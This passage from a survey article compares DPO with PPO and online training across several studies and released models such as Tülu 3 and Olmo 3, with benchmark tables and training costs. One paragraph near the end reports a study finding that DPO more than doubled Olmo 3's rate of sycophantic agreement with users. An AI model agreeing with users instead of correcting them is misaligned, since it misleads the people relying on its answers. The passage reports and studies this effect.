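The experiments are easier to reconcile than the theories. Geng and colleagues found that widening the gap stops helping beyond a certain point, and the pairs in the study by Pan and colleagues may already have been past it. The results still conflict on whether preferred responses that are better than the model's own keep helping, but the choice of tests may explain much of this. Pan and colleagues report large gains on AlpacaEval 2, while the same improvement in preferred responses raised the GSM8K score only from 79.3% to 80.4%. A gain of 11 points on one test raises an average over 11 tests by just one point.

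Neither study shows that fixed pairs are as good as fresh ones. Pan and colleagues found that mixing in 10% on-policy data raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the preferred responses were good, and from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Choosing better pairs and collecting fresh ones seem to work best together.

### A research agent trained offline

Cost is a stronger argument for fixed data when a model has to search the web. *OffSeeker* reports that 50 steps of online GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter research agent cost about $350 in search fees, and that each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The offline agent started from Qwen3-8B and first learned from 33,000 successful attempts by stronger models. It then trained with DPO on about 21,000 pairs, which set its two best attempts at each task against its two worst.

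DPO improved OffSeeker on all six benchmarks, by 1 to 4 points. The resulting agent was competitive with WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning. Each agent led on three benchmarks, with WebExplorer ahead by five points on the Chinese version of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online.

These agents learned from different data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of offline training. Other results in the same paper suggest that online training sometimes improves an agent much more than DPO did here. It raised the score of one 30-billion-parameter agent on the Chinese test from 28.3% to 44.1%, but it slightly lowered the score of a 9-billion-parameter agent. OffSeeker shows that a good agent is possible without online training, which is useful for a team with little money, but it doesn't rule out that online training would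 have improved the agent further.

### When the annotator falls behind

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* improves fixed data by giving some pairs more weight than others. A small language model learns from human labels on 30% of the pairs and then labels the rest. If its score for the preferred response is higher by $\Delta$, the DPO loss for that pair is multiplied by

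$$2\sigma(\Delta) - 1.$$

A lead of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, while a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.05, so near-ties have little effect on training.

A 7-billion-parameter Qwen policy trained with a 0.5-billion-parameter annotator gave responses that a reward model scored above the starting model's 75.2% of the time on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues. Ordinary DPO with human labels on every pair reached 72.7%. With smaller models from the OPT family, ordinary DPO did better, 71.9% to 69.9%.

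The method did worse online, where the policy's responses moved away from those the annotator had learned from. For a 3-billion-parameter policy, the score fell from 61.3% offline to 55.1% online on the dialogues, and from 56.6% to 46.2% on summaries.

A third run suggests that this result comes from the annotator rather than from an advantage of fixed data. Online DPO with a separate, ready-made reward model scored 85.3% on the dialogues and 66.9% on summaries, well above both versions of the weighted method. That reward model had only about 0.5 billion parameters, so a small annotator can be good enough for online training if it can still recognize good responses after the policy has changed.

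## Comparisons of whole training pipelines and the record of released models

Xu, Fu and colleagues point out in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) that by early 2024, models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks, while the best-known chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, were trained with PPO. Two teams compared the methods directly that year.

Besides the policy and the reward model, PPO trains a value model to estimate how much better or worse each token turned out than expected. It then makes the better tokens more likely and the worse ones less likely, while limiting how far each update can move the policy.

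### Dialogue, safety and code

Xu and colleagues began with a counterexample similar to one from Song and colleagues, in which a policy fits the only preference pair perfectly but writes an unseen response 90% of the time. PPO cannot learn this policy because the reference model never writes that response, so the KL penalty would be infinite.

In an experiment with a small network, eight prompts and eight responses, DPO training raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 11% to 23%. The reward model also overrated some unseen responses, but PPO's KL penalty kept the policy from favoring them.

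The next test used Llama 2 7B and SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for safety and helpfulness. The starting model was trained on general instructions, so its responses were quite different from those in the preference pairs. After PPO, 99.5% of the model's responses were safe, compared with only 55.4% after DPO. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the DPO figure to 71.8%. Two rounds of iterative DPO, in which the model wrote new responses and a reward model labeled them, raised it to 99.7%, although the responses were still much less helpful than PPO's. Most of DPO's shortfall in safety therefore came from the dataset's old responses, since the same loss worked well on new ones.

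Differences in ordinary dialogue were smaller. Human judges preferred PPO's responses to DPO's 45% of the time, preferred DPO's 29% of the time, and otherwise called a tie. Against iterative DPO, PPO led by only 38% to 33%. GPT-4 judged 100 prompts in the same comparison, and if the human judges saw about as many, PPO's lead over iterative DPO could easily be due to chance.

PPO's advantage was largest in programming. The table shows what percentage of problems each version of the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama solved. On APPS, a model had five attempts at each problem. On CodeContest, it wrote 1,000 programs and submitted ten that passed the public tests.

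| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 15.2 |
| DPO on fixed pairs | – | – | – | 0.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| PPO, basic version | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | – |
| PPO, improved version | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 22.4 |

The basic version of PPO did worse than iterative DPO. PPO did better after its training was changed to rescale the value model's estimates within each batch, use much larger batches, and slowly update the reference model toward the policy. The last change resembles the reference-model updates that produced most of the humanline gains.

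Xu and colleagues gave DPO less attention than PPO. They tried several batch sizes and values of beta for DPO but report only one learning rate, $10^{-6}$. On code, they trained PPO for 16 passes through the problems and kept the best checkpoint, but they trained DPO for only one pass because even that made the model worse. The DPO model that solved no CodeContest problems wrote meaningless snippets, which looks more like a failed training run than a fair measure of what DPO can do.

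PPO also had an unusually accurate reward in these experiments. Running each program against test cases shows almost perfectly whether it works, so PPO avoided the errors of a learned reward model. Iterative DPO used the same test cases to label its pairs, but when the model had written no correct program, the preferred response came from the dataset, so some of the training data was still off-policy.

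In a further test with the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama, DPO depended much more than PPO on supervised fine-tuning beforehand. Without it, DPO solved 0.24% of APPS problems and PPO solved 13.8%. With it, DPO solved 12.8% and PPO solved 15.1%. A developer who skipped that step would conclude that DPO is useless for code, even though including it reduces PPO's lead to 2.3 percentage points.

### Data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

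*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the parts of the pipeline separately. It started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter chatbot built on Llama 2 that averaged 56.8 on 11 tests.

| Change | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Worst to best of 14 preference datasets, with DPO | 51.5 | 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B to 70B reward model, with PPO | 62.2 | 62.8 |
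| More varied data for the 13B reward model | 62.2 | 61.6 |
| Extra math and coding prompts, with the 70B reward model | 62.8 | 62.4 |

The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of algorithm. PPO did better than DPO on all five datasets used to compare them, but by only 0.7 points on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, and trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning step by step, which may explain some of the gain on reasoning tasks.

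Better reward models had limited benefits for the policy. Training the 13-billion-parameter reward model on more varied data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models judge responses, from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy trained with it performed slightly worse. The 70-billion-parameter reward model helped mainly in math, where it raised the GSM8K score from 53% to 58%. Using prompts from GSM8K's own training set raised the score to 62%. Unlike ordinary DPO, PPO can use such prompts without new preference labels.

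This comparison is fairer than the one by Xu and colleagues because Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods in pilot experiments and gave them the same labeled pairs. DPO worked best with a beta of 0.01, a tenth of Xu and colleagues' default, and half their learning rate. But PPO had far more computing time. On the best dataset, it took three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model, whereas DPO took 9 hours.

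A faster version of PPO, which generated responses in larger batches, cut policy training from 60 hours to 12. It scored 61.1 on average, compared with 61.0 for DPO. The standard PPO setup scored 61.7 in that test but 62.2 in the main comparison, so differences of half a point may be noise, and PPO's average lead is not much larger than that.

PPO could also fail in more ways than DPO. With Llama 3 8B and a 70-billion-parameter reward model, PPO averaged 65.8, compared with 64.1 for DPO. Adding math and coding prompts to the same PPO setup reduced the average to 58.9 and the reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6.

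Neither study separates the effect of PPO's loss from the effect of its fresh responses. Ivison and colleagues did not test online DPO, and the iterative DPO in the other study used much less frequent updates than PPO. In later experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, online DPO did about as well as GRPO, which suggests that fresh responses account for much of PPO's advantage.

### DPO in released models

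Developers adopted DPO widely despite these results. Lambert credits Zephyr, released in October 2023, with starting the trend, and lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 2 and 3, and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 340B among the models that followed. He puts DPO "a hair behind" reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons. But he argues that data usually matters more than the algorithm, and that DPO lets a team test new data quickly.

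More recently, developers have mostly used DPO as one of several training stages. In Tülu 3, it comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. SmolLM3, a small open model, went through supervised fine-tuning and DPO but no reinforcement learning, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a later family of open models.

Lambert describes two other pipelines from 2025. Liquid AI trained LFM2 with a length-normalized form of DPO on semi-online data, followed by reinforcement learning. For Nemotron 3, Nvidia combined DPO with a loss that classifies single responses as good or bad. It used both in one offline stage, on data scored by a reward model.

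The practice continued in 2026. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model with a new architecture. Its developers finished training it with DPO on the same pairs they had used for Olmo 3. In *Limite 1B*, Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026) describe a one-billion-parameter math model that learned first from other models' solutions, then from one pass of offline, length-normalized DPO, and then from reinforcement learning. It scored 94% on AIME 2026, a difficult high-school math contest, though that result reflects the whole pipeline.

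| Model | Place of DPO | Source of the preferences | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Before reinforcement learning | Language-model judge | Fixed |
| SmolLM3 | After fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning | A stronger and a weaker model | Fixed |
| Olmo 3 Think | Before reinforcement learning | A stronger and a weaker model | Fixed |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Before reinforcement learning | The same, plus a GPT-4.1 judge | Fixed |
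| LFM2 | Before reinforcement learning | – | Partly refreshed |
| Nemotron 3 | Combined with a second loss | Reward model | Fixed |
| Olmo Hybrid | Last stage | Reused from Olmo 3 Instruct | Fixed |
| Limite 1B | Before reinforcement learning | – | Fixed |

The criticism that DPO trains on fixed data is less serious when reinforcement learning follows DPO, because the later stage trains on the model's own responses and can correct some of the mistakes that DPO leaves or creates. Olmo Hybrid and SmolLM3 have no reinforcement learning stage after DPO to make these corrections.

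### What the DPO stage added to Olmo 3

Olmo 3's developers published scores after each training stage, which shows what DPO contributed. For the Think models, which reason at length before answering, they used 200,000 prompts and applied the delta learning idea from Geng and colleagues. Qwen3 32B generated every preferred response, and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one. For the Instruct models, which answer without long reasoning, the developers added some longer conversations and pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

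The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter models. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit.

| Test | Think: fine-tuned | Think: after DPO | Think: final | Instruct: fine-tuned | Instruct: after DPO | Instruct: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 | 69.6 | 74.6 | 71.6 | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
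| LiveCodeBench | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

DPO improved most of these skills, with large gains in math and chat for the Instruct model. The Think model gained more than seven points in programming, which also shows that the failures Xu and colleagues reported are not a general limit of DPO. The main weakness was in following precise instructions, where the Think model became slightly worse after DPO and much better after reinforcement learning.

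A separate experiment compared combinations of stages, using an average over ten tests. The fine-tuned Think model scored 70.1. DPO alone raised this to 72.7, reinforcement learning alone to 71.9, and DPO followed by reinforcement learning to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run, so the 0.8-point gap between the two methods used alone means little. The advantage of using both is more convincing because *Olmo 3* also reports that, on individual tests, reinforcement learning starting from the fine-tuned model sometimes matched reinforcement learning starting from the DPO model but never exceeded it.

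When the developers fine-tuned an earlier version of the model on the preferred responses alone, its average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on pairs containing those responses instead raised it to 72.9, so the gain did not come simply from seeing good answers. The model had little left to learn by imitating Qwen3 32B, but it could still learn from how Qwen3 32B's responses differed from those of a much weaker model.

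Zhao and colleagues classify offline preference training mainly as a way to improve behavior that a model can already produce, but Olmo 3 may be an exception. After DPO, its 7-billion-parameter Think model solved more AIME problems at least once in up to 32 attempts, so DPO seems to have enabled the model to solve some new problems as well as making it more consistent.

The developers also had to stop DPO early to get the best results, whereas reinforcement learning kept helping for much longer. When they extended reinforcement learning for the 32-billion-parameter Think model from 750 to 2,300 steps, its score rose from 76.8 to 80.6 on AIME 2024 and from 47.6 to 68.1 on IFBench, another test of precise instructions. The model was still improving when they ran out of computing power and had to stop. However, its AlpacaEval 2 win rate, which had risen from 69.1% to 78.6% with DPO, was back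 at 69.1% after the extended run.

These gains took a lot of computing time, which DPO avoids by training on a fixed set of responses. Reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model first took about 15 days, and a later rerun on improved software took six. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 machines generated responses while eight trained the policy, and the training machines spent three-quarters of their time waiting for responses.

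### Whose preferences the labels record

No person or judge compared the two responses in each Olmo 3 Think pair, so the label records only which model wrote which response. Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on the ten tests and Qwen3 0.6B averages 35.1, so the label will usually favor the better answer. But when both models solve an easy problem, the label still marks one solution as worse. *Olmo 3* explicitly presents preference training as a way to improve capabilities, whereas earlier work had treated it mainly as a way to align models with human values.

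The success of such pipelines therefore shows that the DPO loss can extract a useful signal from preference pairs that are inexpensive to collect, but it is little evidence of whether DPO captures what people want.

The same pairs also had the unintended effect of making the model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user instead of correcting them, more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training on the pairs from stronger and weaker models produced more sycophantic agreement than training on the pairs judged by GPT-4.1. As with the bold headings in Geng and colleagues' experiment, DPO can reinforce any consistent difference between the two responses, including one that a judge might have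 objected to.

Human labels are not necessarily better. When Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on the 2024 version of the votes from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers compare chatbots, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. They suggest that the volunteers tended to prefer more toxic responses. The volunteers may also have disliked refusals. In either case, a model that predicted their choices well would be a poor guide to what a developer wants from a public chatbot, as critics of the likelihood objective would expect.

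The best dataset in that study was UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labeled. Part of its advantage may come from the tests, since GPT-4 also judges AlpacaEval. Ivison and colleagues note that optimizing a policy more strongly for GPT-4's preferences raises its AlpacaEval 2 score while its GSM8K score falls. Exam questions have objective answers, but they don't measure whether people value a response. A stronger test would be to train separate models on human and model labels for the same responses, then have people other than the labelers judge the results.

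### A solid model but not the best one

Lambert, who worked on both the study by Ivison and colleagues and Olmo 3, calls DPO a path to "a good/solid model, but not to the best model". One reason he gives is that a fixed dataset covers only some of the responses a model might write, which slightly lowers the best performance DPO can reach. Another is that most large laboratories have enough engineers to run methods that can reach higher performance. He thinks DPO works especially well when a model has learned from many different teachers, as Olmo 3 did, and may add less to a cleaner training process.

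He offers these reasons as hypotheses for why DPO rarely comes up in discussions of the most advanced models. Outsiders can't easily check them, because the leading laboratories disclose little about how they train their models. The developers who publish full training recipes tend to have smaller budgets, and DPO's low cost matters most to them. DPO's frequent appearance in their reports is therefore good evidence that it is practical, but weak evidence about what a laboratory with more resources would choose.

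Olmo 3's results partly support Lambert. Reinforcement learning kept improving the largest Think model long after DPO had finished, but it started from a model that DPO had already improved. In the experiment that compared combinations of stages, reinforcement learning ran for only 1,000 steps, so a longer run without DPO might have caught up.
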